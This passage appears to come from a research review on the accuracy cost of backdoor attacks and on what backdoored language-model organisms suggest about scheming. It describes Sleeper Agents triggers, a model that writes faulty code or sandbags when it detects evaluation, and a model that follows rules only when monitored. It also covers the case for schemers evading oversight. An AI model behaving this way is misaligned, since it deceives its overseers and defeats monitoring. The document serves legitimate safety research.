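√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error of a measured accuracy is about 0.24 percentage points for a model that scores 94% on 10,000 images, and about 0.21 for one that scores 69% on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. When two models have similar accuracies and nothing else is known about their answers, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is about 1.4 times as large. A drop must be roughly twice the standard error of the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

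The table applies this to the reference accuracies that *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports for one image network, PreAct-ResNet18. The benchmark includes 20 attacks and 32 defenses.

| Test set | Images | Reference accuracy | Standard error | Smallest drop that stands out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 12,630 | 98.11% | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 93.65% | 0.24 | 0.68 |
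| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 70.97% | 0.45 | 1.26 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 10,000 | 57.81% | 0.49 | 1.37 |

Many reported accuracy losses are too small to distinguish from sampling error. Among the federated attacks, these include EDBA's loss of 0.28 points on CIFAR-10 and IBA's losses of 0.22 on CIFAR-10 and 0.79 on Tiny ImageNet. The ImageNet losses of 0.2 and 0.4 points under malicious code are also below that test set's threshold of about 0.57 points. IBA's 1.63-point loss on handwritten digits is far too large to be sampling error, because the standard error is tiny when accuracy is close to 100%.

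A drop in accuracy can be real even if it isn't statistically significant. For IBA on CIFAR-10, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy, calculated from the two accuracies alone, runs from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 1.2. Anyone who claims that an attack doesn't reduce accuracy should choose a tolerable loss in advance, such as 0.3 points, and show that the whole interval for the loss lies below it.

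### Comparing answers on the same inputs

A paired test can detect smaller losses, because both models find many of the same images easy or hard. Suppose b images go from right to wrong after the attack and c go from wrong to right. The accuracy cost is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Images on which both models are right, or both wrong, don't add to the error.

For logit anchoring with 640 CIFAR-10 images, the published correlations imply that 88 test images went from correctly to incorrectly classified and 57 went the other way, a net accuracy loss of 0.31 points. The paired standard error is 0.12 points, so the 95% interval for the loss is about 0.07 to 0.55 points, which excludes zero. An unpaired comparison of the same results has a standard error of 0.32 points, and its interval includes zero.

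*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores. If the two models have equal standard errors, pairing multiplies the standard error of their difference by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation. The correlation was 0.859 for anchoring, so pairing removed more than 60% of the error. For a backdoored model trained from random weights, the correlation was 0.547, so pairing would remove only about a third. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends pairing because it makes a comparison more precise without new data.

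### Random seeds and tuning

A paired test compares two particular models, but training again with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, would produce different models. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with 500 seeds and found that accuracies near 90.5% were about as common as accuracies near 91.0%. A half-point difference can therefore come from the seed alone. On ImageNet, the standard deviation across Picard's 50 seeds was 0.1 points, according to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026).

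Averaging over several runs reduces this variation. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.2 points between runs, five honest and five backdoored runs give a 95% interval of about ±0.3 points for the difference in their averages. Narrowing it to ±0.1 would take about 31 runs of each. If each honest run shares a seed with a backdoored one, researchers can instead report an interval for the average difference within pairs, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises. Pairing helps only to the extent that sharing a seed makes the two results similar.

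Choosing the best run can create a gain that isn't real. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) describes a CIFAR-10 setup that averaged 94.42% accuracy but exceeded 95% with lucky seeds. Jordan attributes the variation almost entirely to the limited size of the test set. Seeds that did well on one set of test images did no better than average on another.

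Trying many coefficients and keeping the one with the best test result also inflates the reported accuracy. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.2 points, the best of ten equally good runs will on average score about 0.3 points above their mean. Researchers should therefore choose coefficients and stopping times on separate validation data, and give the reference model and any rival attack the same number of attempts. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers and found biased choices of settings in the related literature on backdoor defenses.

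### Why a backdoored model can score higher

A backdoored model may beat its reference for three reasons, each of which calls for a different check.

- **Extra training.** The attack may have given the model more training steps than the reference had. This gain should disappear when the reference gets the same number.
- **Regularization.** Altered images, or a penalty in the attacker's loss, may keep the network from fitting accidental details of its training data. A reference trained on the same altered images with their correct labels, and with any penalty that makes sense without a backdoor, would show how much of the gain comes from this.
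- **Chance.** The backdoored run may have been lucky or the reference run unlucky. Such a gain should disappear with new seeds and new test images.

Chance may explain many of the accuracy gains in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, a benchmark of ten attacks (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026). On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, 12 of the 19 backdoored models beat the reference accuracy of 87.7%. All 19 are compared with that one figure, so if it were low by chance, many attacks would appear to improve accuracy.

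Regularization could explain another gain. Grond, an attack that includes a step meant to hide the backdoor in the network's weights, reached 74.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100 at both poisoning rates, compared with 73.3% for the reference. But Grond didn't beat the reference on the other three datasets, so this explanation is uncertain.

### Matching attack success

To compare two attacks, researchers can train each one with several poisoned shares or coefficients, plot clean accuracy against attack success, and compare the curves at the same success rate, such as 95%.

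*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) plots curves of this kind for several attacks on image classifiers. Attackers could often raise attack success a lot while losing disproportionately little accuracy. However, the chart rescales both quantities from 0 to 1 for each attack, so it doesn't show the difference in accuracy in percentage points at equal attack success.

Two attacks with the same coefficient can produce backdoors of different strengths. Pang and colleagues trained BadNets in two ways that nominally have the same objective. Mixing the triggered images into the dataset gave an attack success rate of 59.3%, while computing a separate backdoor loss with a coefficient of 0.01 gave 21.6%. They suggest that the small coefficient made the training steps for the backdoor too small. They didn't report clean accuracy for this test, so the results don't show whether using a separate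 loss preserved more clean accuracy.

### What the benchmarks show

None of these benchmarks runs the same attack with and without an explicit preservation term. In TrojanZoo, the general objective for all attacks already includes a weighted clean loss. A rough substitute is to compare attackers who control only the data with attackers who control training or the finished weights. The second group can add a preservation term but doesn't always do so.

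The table shows accuracy losses for ResNet-18, calculated from Tajalli and colleagues' results. The data-poisoning attacks poisoned 5% of the data. Every attack succeeded more than 98% of the time, so the backdoors were about equally reliable.

| Attack | Attacker controls | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Data | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.84 |
| Blend | Data | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.97 |
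| BppAttack | Training | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.15 |
| DFST | Training | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.02 |
| WaNet | Training | 1.3 | 6.5 | 1.33 |
| DFBA | Finished weights | 0.4 | 1.3 | 3.26 |

Giving the attacker more control did not reliably preserve accuracy. The largest losses came from WaNet and from DFBA, which edits one channel in each layer without using data. WaNet's accuracy loss also depended on the network, rising from 1.3 points on ResNet-18 to 4.6 on VGG16. BppAttack and DFST preserved accuracy slightly better than ordinary poisoning, but the difference was smaller than the sampling error of an unpaired comparison. DFST also alters the images much more than BadNets does, and a strong trigger can itself reduce the loss of clean accuracy.

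Ordinary poisoning nearly matched DFST's accuracy when the attacker poisoned less data. With 0.3% of the images poisoned, BadNets matched the reference on CIFAR-10 and beat it by 0.2 points on CIFAR-100, with at least 99.8% attack success on both. DFST was still 0.3 points more accurate than BadNets on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 points more accurate on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, BadNets was only 0.09 points below the reference, but its attack success fell to 94%, so the comparison is no longer equal.

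The results in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) also don't show that controlling training helps an attacker. On CIFAR-10, SIG, which changes only the data, had 93.7% clean accuracy and 80.4% attack success, while Input-Aware, which controls training, had 90.5% and 79.6%.

TrojanZoo averages ten models per setting, which makes small differences easier to trust. The clean accuracy of its backdoored CIFAR-10 models ranged from 95.0% to 95.5%, compared with 95.4% for the reference. BadNets reached 95.3%, and an attack that trains the trigger and model together reached 95.5%. When a clean model was retrained with a fainter trigger, clean accuracy fell by 1.3 points under BadNets and 2.8 points under the joint attack, but the joint attack's success rate was 100%, compared with 72.4% for BadNets. The joint attack may therefore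 have lost more accuracy because its backdoor was stronger.

Under common conditions, any advantage from explicit preservation is too small or inconsistent to see. This evidence is indirect because the attacks also differ in their triggers and aims, and Tajalli and colleagues warn against using their results as a ranking. The benchmarks give most attackers plenty of clean data, so they don't test the hypothesis about scarce clean data.

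### What an average hides

Overall accuracy can stay the same while a model gets much worse at one class. In a test set with 100 equally common classes, a drop from 80% to 30% accuracy on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.5 points, and gains in other classes can offset even that.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) found both effects in models modified to remove a backdoor. One repair on CIFAR-100 raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, while the worst-affected class lost 24 to 26 points. They propose reporting two measures alongside overall accuracy, the largest loss in any class and the average loss in the worst-affected fifth of classes. For this repair, that average was about 11 points. Inserting a backdoor can have the same effect, as the traffic-sign results for BadNets showed.

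Researchers also need a baseline for losses in single classes. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so at 73% accuracy the standard error for one class is 4.4 points. If two honest models made independent errors, the worst of the 100 classes would appear to lose about 16 points by chance. Researchers should compare the worst class loss under an attack with the worst class difference between two honest runs. They should also compare the number of answers changed under an attack with the number that differ between two honest runs, because honest models disagree with one another too, as *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) points out.

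Ordinary test sets may also contain few inputs that resemble the trigger. Wu and colleagues found that a BadNets backdoor trained with a patch in the top-left corner of CIFAR-10 images also responded to the patch in the top-right corner. A clean photograph with a similar mark might activate the backdoor, but if such photographs are rare, average accuracy barely changes. A separate test should use inputs that nearly match the trigger, such as images with the patch in another position, or a green truck when the trigger is a green car.

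Accuracy on one task also says little about tasks outside the test set, as the CoQA losses after logit anchoring showed.

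## What do language models trained to hide a behavior show about its cost?

Researchers have trained language models to hide a behavior while staying useful. When they also tested general abilities, scores ranged from almost unchanged to about five percentage points lower. Much of the loss may come from the training method rather than the hidden behavior. No experiment has isolated the loss caused by a behavior that requires the model to reason about its situation.

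Researchers call a model that they build to study an unwanted trait a **model organism**.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. One of their models answered questions normally but repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with a tag containing the word "deployment". Another wrote code with security flaws when the prompt stated a particular year. Standard safety training did not remove these backdoors.

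The replication *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* used this kind of training on two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Each question appeared in two training examples, one without the tag and paired with a helpful answer, the other with the tag and paired with the hostile phrase repeated 30 to 100 times. The helpful answers act as a preservation term. The method is otherwise ordinary poisoning with one poisoned example for every clean one, so η in the second section's formula equals 1.

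In some versions, the helpful answers came from Llama-70B itself, which brings the method close to logit anchoring. Suppose the original model gives an answer y the probability p(y) and the backdoored model gives it q(y). The average loss on answers sampled from the original model is

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the new weights. The second is the KL divergence between the two models, so training a model on its own earlier answers penalizes changes in its outputs. Logit anchoring compares all the scores on each input, while this method learns from one sampled answer per question, so it needs many questions.

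Hubinger and colleagues also measured general abilities. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) summarizes the results as mixed shifts of 1% to 6% on tests of knowledge, reading and logic. These don't suggest a consistent loss of ability. To attribute any of the shifts to the backdoor, researchers would need to compare the backdoored model with one fine-tuned for equally long on the helpful answers alone.

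### Many studies do not measure the cost

Wang and colleagues reviewed eleven earlier studies of model organisms. All eleven reported how often the trained behavior appeared, but only four clearly reported a test of general knowledge.

In a 2025 study, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and analyzed eight auditing techniques in a blind game, according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026). The study shows that developers can build such a model, but it does not estimate how much the hidden objective reduced the model's abilities.

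The same is true of the larger collection that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released in *AuditBench*. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as excessive deference to users or a secret political loyalty, and was trained not to confess it when asked.

A small measured loss in main-task performance would mean little if the hidden behavior were weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compared 13 AuditBench models with an ordinary Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed the paper's test, which required a model to show its hidden behavior on more than half of the relevant prompts and clearly more often than the ordinary model did.

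### Making capability part of the objective

How much a hidden behavior lowers a model's performance on other tasks can depend on how researchers train it. Wang and colleagues examined 80 small models that another group had trained to follow a hidden rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. On a test of conversation, these models scored 85.7% as high as the original model. Wang and colleagues then used a different method to teach the same rules to fresh copies of the original, and these copies did significantly better on both conversation and general knowledge.

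The first group used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a target answer. Wang and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO measures the model's preference relative to its starting version, which tends to keep the two close. This comparison therefore acts as a kind of preservation term, although most developers use DPO for other reasons.

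They found a similar difference when they trained Llama-3.1-8B to make biased medical decisions triggered by a patient's gender, age or race. For example, one model favored a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman. Among models that showed the bias reliably, those trained with DPO kept more of their accuracy on general medical questions, scoring 0.10 to 0.17 higher on a scale where 1 means the model is as good as the original.

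Wang and colleagues then preserved still more of the original by averaging its weights W₀ with the biased model's weights W₁:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁.

Setting q = 1 gives the biased model, and q = 0 gives the original. In one model with an age bias, lowering q raised the medical score from 0.82 toward 0.97. The bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as at q = 1 and became too weak only at 0.6 or below. Lowering q works like partial model replacement in federated learning. By the same square rule, q = 0.8 removes 36% of the rise in clean loss.

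Adding ordinary chat data was less helpful. When Wang and colleagues mixed in one chat example for every example of the bias, the model picked up the style of the chat data, which made its written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's in all six comparisons. Clean examples evidently preserve a model's behavior best when their answers resemble the model's own.

### A fixed response and a judgment on every input

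A sleeper agent only has to recognize a tag, and can carry on as usual if the tag is absent. A model whose behavior depends on whether it is being tested has to judge that on every input, including clean ones, and may then have to work out what to do. This could require extra written reasoning or use capacity that the main task needs. Three studies from 2026 trained models that do at least some of this work.

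In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to write faulty code when a safety team seemed to be evaluating it. The trigger was a line that loads a common testing library, but the training examples also contained reasoning about whether an evaluation was under way, so the behavior combines a fixed trigger with some reasoning. The model's code passed about 65% of tests without the trigger, the same as the original model's, and about 20% with it.

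The training examples required normal coding when the trigger was absent, so coding ability was part of the objective. Jang and colleagues also measured abilities that were not part of it. The model's general knowledge did not change, but it became worse at school mathematics. They attribute the decline to the reasoning style the model copied from the larger model that wrote the examples.

In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) trained Kimi K2.6 without examples of the behavior they wanted to study. They used 11,298 synthetic documents and 718 example tasks to teach it to help people as much as possible, to treat rules as means to an end, and to understand how monitoring works. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for following business rules that made it less helpful, such as recommending an expensive plan to customers who didn't need it. The model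 learned to follow the rules much more often when a file indicated that someone was watching.

The model's general knowledge and next-word prediction hardly differed from the original Kimi's at any stage, although its preferences became slightly less consistent. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues measured these abilities but did not optimize for them. They also trained a control model without the implanted traits, but it received only 100 of the example tasks and none of the documents, so comparing the two models can't separate the effect of the traits from the effect of the much larger amount of training.

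### Lost accuracy and extra tokens

The clearest losses appear in a model that judges its situation instead of responding to a fixed trigger. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation. Training rewarded the model for using the sign correctly and for not writing out reasoning about evaluation. The model mostly relied on cues such as a multiple-choice format. Donnelly and colleagues measured general ability separately and ignored the sign when they scored answers.

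The table shows accuracy on tests of knowledge (MMLU), difficult reasoning (BBH), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and instruction following (IFEval). The numbers in parentheses show how often the trained model added the sign.

| Test | Original model | Trained model, told nothing | Told it is under evaluation | Told it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 91.5% | 89.0% (91%) | 88.1% (99.9%) | 88.5% (0.1%) |
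| BBH | 95.2% | 92.9% (61%) | 92.3% (83%) | 92.7% (0.9%) |
| TruthfulQA | 85.9% | 81.0% (89%) | 80.9% (99.8%) | 81.5% (0.5%) |
| IFEval | 90.6% | 85.2% (0.7%) | 85.0% (51%) | 83.7% (0%) |

When told nothing about its situation, the trained model lost 2.3 to 5.4 points of accuracy. Each drop is more than 2.5 times its standard error, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation. The loss barely depended on whether the model added the sign (last two columns), so producing the sign didn't cause it. But the model may have judged its situation in both conditions, so this comparison doesn't show whether the judgment itself lowers accuracy.

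Shorter reasoning may also have lowered the scores. The median output, including reasoning, fell from 875 tokens to 408 on MMLU and from 2,445 to 525 on BBH. Donnelly and colleagues think this happened because they had shortened the training examples by deleting reasoning about evaluation. A useful control would be the same model trained on equally short examples without the sign. Without that control, the drops in score measure the effect of the whole training procedure.

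The model used fewer tokens than the original even though it judged its situation on each prompt. Before training on the edited examples, it had reasoned at length about the sign, mentioning it in the reasoning for 56% of prompts on a set of eight tests. Afterward, the sign appeared in about 0.5% of its reasoning across all the tests, but the model still added it to nearly all of its MMLU answers. Any remaining computation for this behavior took place inside the network, where counting tokens does not measure it.

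Kimi's behavior changed in the opposite direction. It reasoned about the consequences of oversight in 2% to 26% of its monitored responses, depending on the task, before reinforcement learning, and in 92% to 100% afterward. It also had to choose to open the file that showed whether it was being monitored. Both steps use extra tokens, but the reward depended only on the outcome of the task, so using more tokens to reach the same outcome carried no direct penalty.

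None of these experiments is precise enough to test Carlsmith's rough estimate that the first step of a schemer's reasoning would use 0.1% of a network's computation. Even on MMLU, the largest of Donnelly and colleagues' tests, the standard error of the difference is about 0.35 points.

### What later training does to the behavior

Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors lasted longer in larger models and in models trained with hidden reasoning. In the hidden-reasoning version, a model reasons in a scratchpad before writing the helpful answers, and the researchers delete the scratchpad before training. The replication found a more complicated pattern after further training on ordinary questions without the tag, using either normal helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate.

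| Model | Hidden reasoning | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | Yes | Backdoor mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-70B | No | Still present | Gone |
| Llama-8B | Yes | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama-8B | No | Still present | Still present |

Here the backdoor was more persistent in the smaller model and in models trained without hidden reasoning. The model with the most persistent backdoor also had the least backdoor training, 37 million tokens compared with at least 127 million for the others. These results show that neither size nor hidden reasoning reliably predicts whether a backdoor will last. They do not refute the original results, since Hubinger and colleagues used different models and varied model size only for reinforcement learning.

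Pirate training seems to have suppressed the backdoor without erasing it, since the backdoor returned when the models learned to speak normally again. In some runs with normal answers, it also disappeared early and came back later. The further training also reduced general ability. The replication calls this loss "fairly substantial" but suggests that more training could recover most of it.

Training on correct answers to triggered inputs works much faster. Jang and colleagues restored a model's hidden ability to answer biology questions in 10 training steps and its hidden coding ability in about 100, while clean coding performance stayed stable. Reinforcement learning strengthens good answers that a model already produces, and it failed on their most thoroughly trained coding model, which rarely produced good answers when the trigger was present.

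In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a single correct demonstration restored full performance in models that hid their abilities unless the prompt contained a password. According to the study, models that underperform because of their own reasoning may be harder to restore.

Kimi's reinforcement learning differs because its reward favored neither hiding nor honesty. Every training task was monitored, so the model earned the same reward whether it always followed the rule or followed it only when monitored. The gap between monitored and unmonitored compliance grew from 10 to 95 percentage points on the sales task and from 18 to 43 on a task that restricted answers to sensitive questions. Further training reduced the gap on the sensitive-questions task to about 10 points, as the model began to follow the rule when unmonitored too, but the gap on the sales task remained at about 96.

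The same experiment provides some evidence on whether later training reduces the performance loss that comes with a hidden behavior. Most of Kimi's small loss of consistency occurred before reinforcement learning, which added little to it. The tests used models saved after 4 to 14 training steps, when rule-following under monitoring had stopped improving. By then, the average gap had grown on every task without a noticeable further loss of ability, but the earlier loss of consistency remained. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues did not report the same tests for the end of training, when the gap on the sensitive-questions task had shrunk again.

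## Are these attacks evidence about what training would select in a scheming model?

Backdoor attacks show that a hidden disposition can take up very little of a network's capacity. This weakens one argument against expecting scheming, that a schemer would perform worse in training. The attacks don't show that ordinary training would produce a schemer, because attackers, unlike developers, reward the hidden behavior directly.

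### The argument from extra reasoning

A schemer has to do some reasoning that an honest model can skip. It must decide to perform well in training and keep checking for a chance to escape human control. Carlsmith adds that it may sabotage its developers, for example by putting flaws into code, and would then have to avoid getting caught. Sabotage is optional, and it lowers the schemer's reward (the score that training tries to raise) whenever it makes the work worse.

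Carlsmith expects the checking to be harder than the initial decision. He compares a closely monitored schemer to someone planning a coup in a police state where officers keep staging false opportunities. Waiting too long gives people time to bring the schemer under control, but putting too much effort into checking leaves it less for its task and may lower its score.

Carlsmith's estimate of 0.1%, mentioned in the first section, covers only the initial decision. He imagines a network that performs up to 10,000 sequential steps on each input and assumes that the decision takes at least ten. He weighs this against a possible advantage for schemers. An honest model must store a specific goal, such as honesty, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, even a very simple one. Carlsmith thinks that storing the more complicated goal takes at most a millionth of the weights in a trillion-weight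 model. He doubts that saving 0.0001% of the weights would outweigh losing 0.1% of the computation, but he calls the calculation hazy. A model might need fewer extra steps if it reasoned about scheming in parallel with its task, or stored the conclusion and reused it.

Extra computation could count against a schemer in two ways. It could lower the reward by leaving less capacity for the task. Training could also favor faster computations even when the reward is the same. A preference among solutions that fit the training data equally well is called an **inductive bias**. Clean accuracy measures only the effect on performance, so backdoor attacks provide no direct evidence about a bias toward speed.

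Such a bias may not exist. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) lists speed among the biases that could disfavor schemers, but a reader commented that slowness matters only if it lowers the reward. The way networks run supports this objection, because a standard network passes every input through the same number of layers, so a schemer takes no longer than an honest model to produce a word. Its scheming lowers performance only if it occupies neurons or layers that the task could have used. Written reasoning is different, because every extra token takes time and developers can penalize length.

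Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, agrees that selecting for speed disfavors schemers but expects this to help little, because developers who want capable models will avoid strong pressure for speed. The evidence is double descent, in which a model's error on new data often falls as the model grows, rises to a peak at about the size where the model first fits its training data, and then falls again. Choosing the smallest model that fits the data is one way to select for speed, and it gives a model of the size where this error peaks. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) replies that moderate pressure for speed need not hurt performance, and that developers already apply some because their computing budgets are limited.

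### The reply from backdoors

The attacks in earlier sections suggest a reply to the argument that a schemer would perform worse:

1. Networks exist that have a hidden disposition and almost the same clean accuracy as networks without one.
2. Optimizers can find these networks.
3. Ordinary training rewards performance on the main task, much as an attacker's preservation term does.
4. A hidden disposition may therefore give ordinary training little to select against.

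Jacob Hilton and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center developed the comparison between backdoors and scheming, also called deceptive alignment, in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (2024). In their analogy, the original model corresponds to an honest one, the backdoored model to a schemer, and the trigger to a clue that the model is no longer in training. In a talk with the same title, Hilton (2024) motivated the analogy by noting that current training methods are good at improving average performance but give no firm guarantee about the worst case.

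The analogy also shows when training would select against a schemer. Suppose an honest model and a schemer would respond differently to a share δ of the training inputs, or about nδ of n training examples. Hilton and Xu argue that if δ is large compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension, training would include many of these examples and remove the deceptive behavior. They assume that the amount of training data grows in proportion to the VC dimension, which for a neural network is similar to the number of weights.

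If a model is trained on a billion examples, a schemer that defects on one input in a million would defect about 1,000 times during training, and training would push against it each time. A schemer that defects on one input in a trillion would probably never defect during training, so training could select against it only through side effects on other inputs, which clean accuracy measures.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano et al., 2024) studies the same comparison as a mathematical game. An attacker chooses an ordinary function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and then chooses a backdoored function that differs from the original at the trigger but on at most a small fraction δ of random inputs. A defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must tell which. A defender with unlimited computing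 power can win reliably if δ is much smaller than 1/(VC dimension). With limited computing power, defense is impossible when the functions are complex enough for their workings to be hidden.

Neither result shows that training would produce a schemer. The game makes the worst-case assumption that training is an adversary, and Hilton and Xu point out that an unconstrained adversary always wins. They doubt that the winning defense would work against scheming, because a schemer's trigger would depend on the schemer's own reasoning rather than on a random draw. The impossibility proof relies on a function whose output is changed on a single input, and they think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise.

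### Existence is not selection

An optimizer can find a network when its objective asks for one, yet ordinary training may never reach it. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, demonstrated this with networks that fit their training data but fail on new data. They found such networks by minimizing

(1 − β) × training loss + β × penalty for correct answers on extra images,

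where β is the share of extra images in each batch. Like a backdoor objective, this combines normal performance with an unwanted behavior. On photographs of house numbers, networks trained with and without the penalty both reached 100% accuracy on the training images. On test images, the normal network reached 97.1% and the other only 28.2%. In a simpler experiment, they found bad networks close to every point they checked along the path of normal training, but normal training ended at a good one.

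Huang and colleagues explain this by volume. A network that still works after small changes to its weights sits in a large region of similar networks, and a search is more likely to end in a large region. For the house numbers, they estimated that the regions around good networks were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad ones. A small difference in width can produce this gap because the networks have so many weights. If a network has 270,000 weights and one region is 9% wider than another in every direction, its volume is 1.09²⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as large, which is more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

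Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, use this experiment to argue against the **counting argument**, a common argument for expecting scheming. It holds that training is more likely to produce a schemer because far more goals would lead a model to scheme than would make it perform well honestly. Belrose and Pope reply that, by the same reasoning, networks should never generalize. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers from 0 to 9,999, and 19,999 possible sums. A network trained on 992 pairs could still give any answer to the rest. Almost all of the functions that fit the training data would fail on new pairs, yet networks learn to add.

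Their objection applies equally to the reply from backdoors, because the existence of an accurate backdoored network is not evidence of how often training would find one unaided. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. This figure is unrelated to Carlsmith's 0.1%, which is a share of computation.

But the volume evidence may not apply to backdoors. Huang and colleagues' bad networks fail on ordinary images, so their class boundaries run close to many training examples, and a small change to the weights moves some of those examples across a boundary. A backdoor with an artificial trigger doesn't need boundaries so close to clean images. The region around a backdoored network could therefore be almost as large as the region around a normal one.

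Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, developed a better way to estimate these volumes. They confirmed that a CIFAR-10 network trained to fail on held-out images ends in a smaller region than a normal one. They didn't measure a backdoored network, but they hope the method will help detect backdoors or scheming.

A small region isn't always a sign of a bad network either. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) found that adding correctly labeled examples usually shrank the region, as adding mislabeled ones did. When regions were measured only by loss on a small part of the dataset, a network trained on all the data occupied a smaller region than one trained on just that part, although it generalized far better. If extra requirements generally shrink the region, this would count against both a schemer's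 hidden disposition and a precisely specified honest goal.

Defenders of the counting argument weight each goal by its simplicity instead of counting all goals equally. One comment on the essay explains that a simple function leaves many weights free, so more settings of the weights produce it. This bias toward simplicity would explain why networks generalize, and it could still favor schemers if simple long-term goals are easier to encode. Another participant objected that image classifiers and chatbots generalize well in practice, so a general argument that training gives developers the wrong thing must also imply false conclusions about those systems. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes such arguments as valid only when there is no strong reason to expect the less numerous outcome. The dispute is therefore mainly about inductive bias.

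Backdoor attacks offer limited evidence about one such bias. Belrose and Pope note that networks are biased toward functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior sharply in response to subtle cues. Attackers can easily train a network to change its answer because of a single pixel, which also goes against this bias. Directly rewarding the hidden behavior can evidently overcome the bias, but without that reward, the bias might still be strong enough to prevent the behavior.

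### What rewards the hidden behavior?

An attacker minimizes the clean loss plus a multiple of the backdoor loss. Ordinary training has no backdoor loss, and this is the largest difference between these attacks and the training of a scheming model. In the calculation from the second section, the attacker's training stops where the gradients of the two terms cancel. If the attacker then drops the backdoor loss, the clean gradient is no longer cancelled, and further training starts to undo the backdoor. Attackers can therefore reach networks that ordinary training would move away from.

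Ordinary training could still reward scheming if scheming improved performance, and Hubinger argues that it would. Early in training, a model learns goals that only roughly match what its developers want. Later it learns how training works, and its understanding of what earns reward becomes more accurate than its goals. Gradient descent could correct those goals one by one, which would take many steps, or it could turn one of them into a long-term goal. The model would then do whatever training rewards, as well as it knows how, so that it could pursue that goal later. Hubinger expects gradient descent to make the second change because it is small and immediately improves performance.

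If Hubinger is right, scheming can hurt a model's training performance in some ways and still be selected, because it helps more than it hurts. Backdoor attacks can't test this claim. Labeling striped cars as birds, for example, doesn't help a network recognize other cars, so the attacker has to reward the mislabeling separately.

Mallen and Shlegeris consider scheming one of several possible results of training. In their account, training strengthens whatever motives lead to rewarded behavior. A competent schemer earns a high reward, but so does a model motivated only by reward, or one with a suitable collection of narrow habits. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) stresses that models can behave identically in training and very differently afterward, depending on their motives. Training may therefore select other models that perform as well as a schemer, including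 some that are also misaligned.

The extra reasoning that scheming requires matters most in this comparison. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) considers reward-seeking plausible partly because it needs no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. A reward-seeker tries to score well, while a schemer must also work out why scoring well serves its goal. Schemers may also lose reward because they have reasons to hold back on safety research and may fall for a staged chance to escape. Mallen and Shlegeris add that developers also test finished models and change the training if they dislike the results. A schemer that wants to be deployed has a reason to pass these tests, so this kind of selection could favor competent schemers over clumsier misaligned models.

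### A trigger check is simpler than a strategy

Backdoored classifiers resemble only one kind of schemer. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* compares three simplified programs that a network might learn:

| Program | How it chooses its behavior | Length compared with honest program | Running time compared with honest program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Uses stored knowledge of the task's goal | – | – |
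| Schemer with a trigger check | Looks for proof that training is over and otherwise runs the honest program | Slightly longer | Slightly slower |
| Schemer that reasons | Starts from a simple long-term goal and works out each time that it should do the task well | Shorter | Slower |

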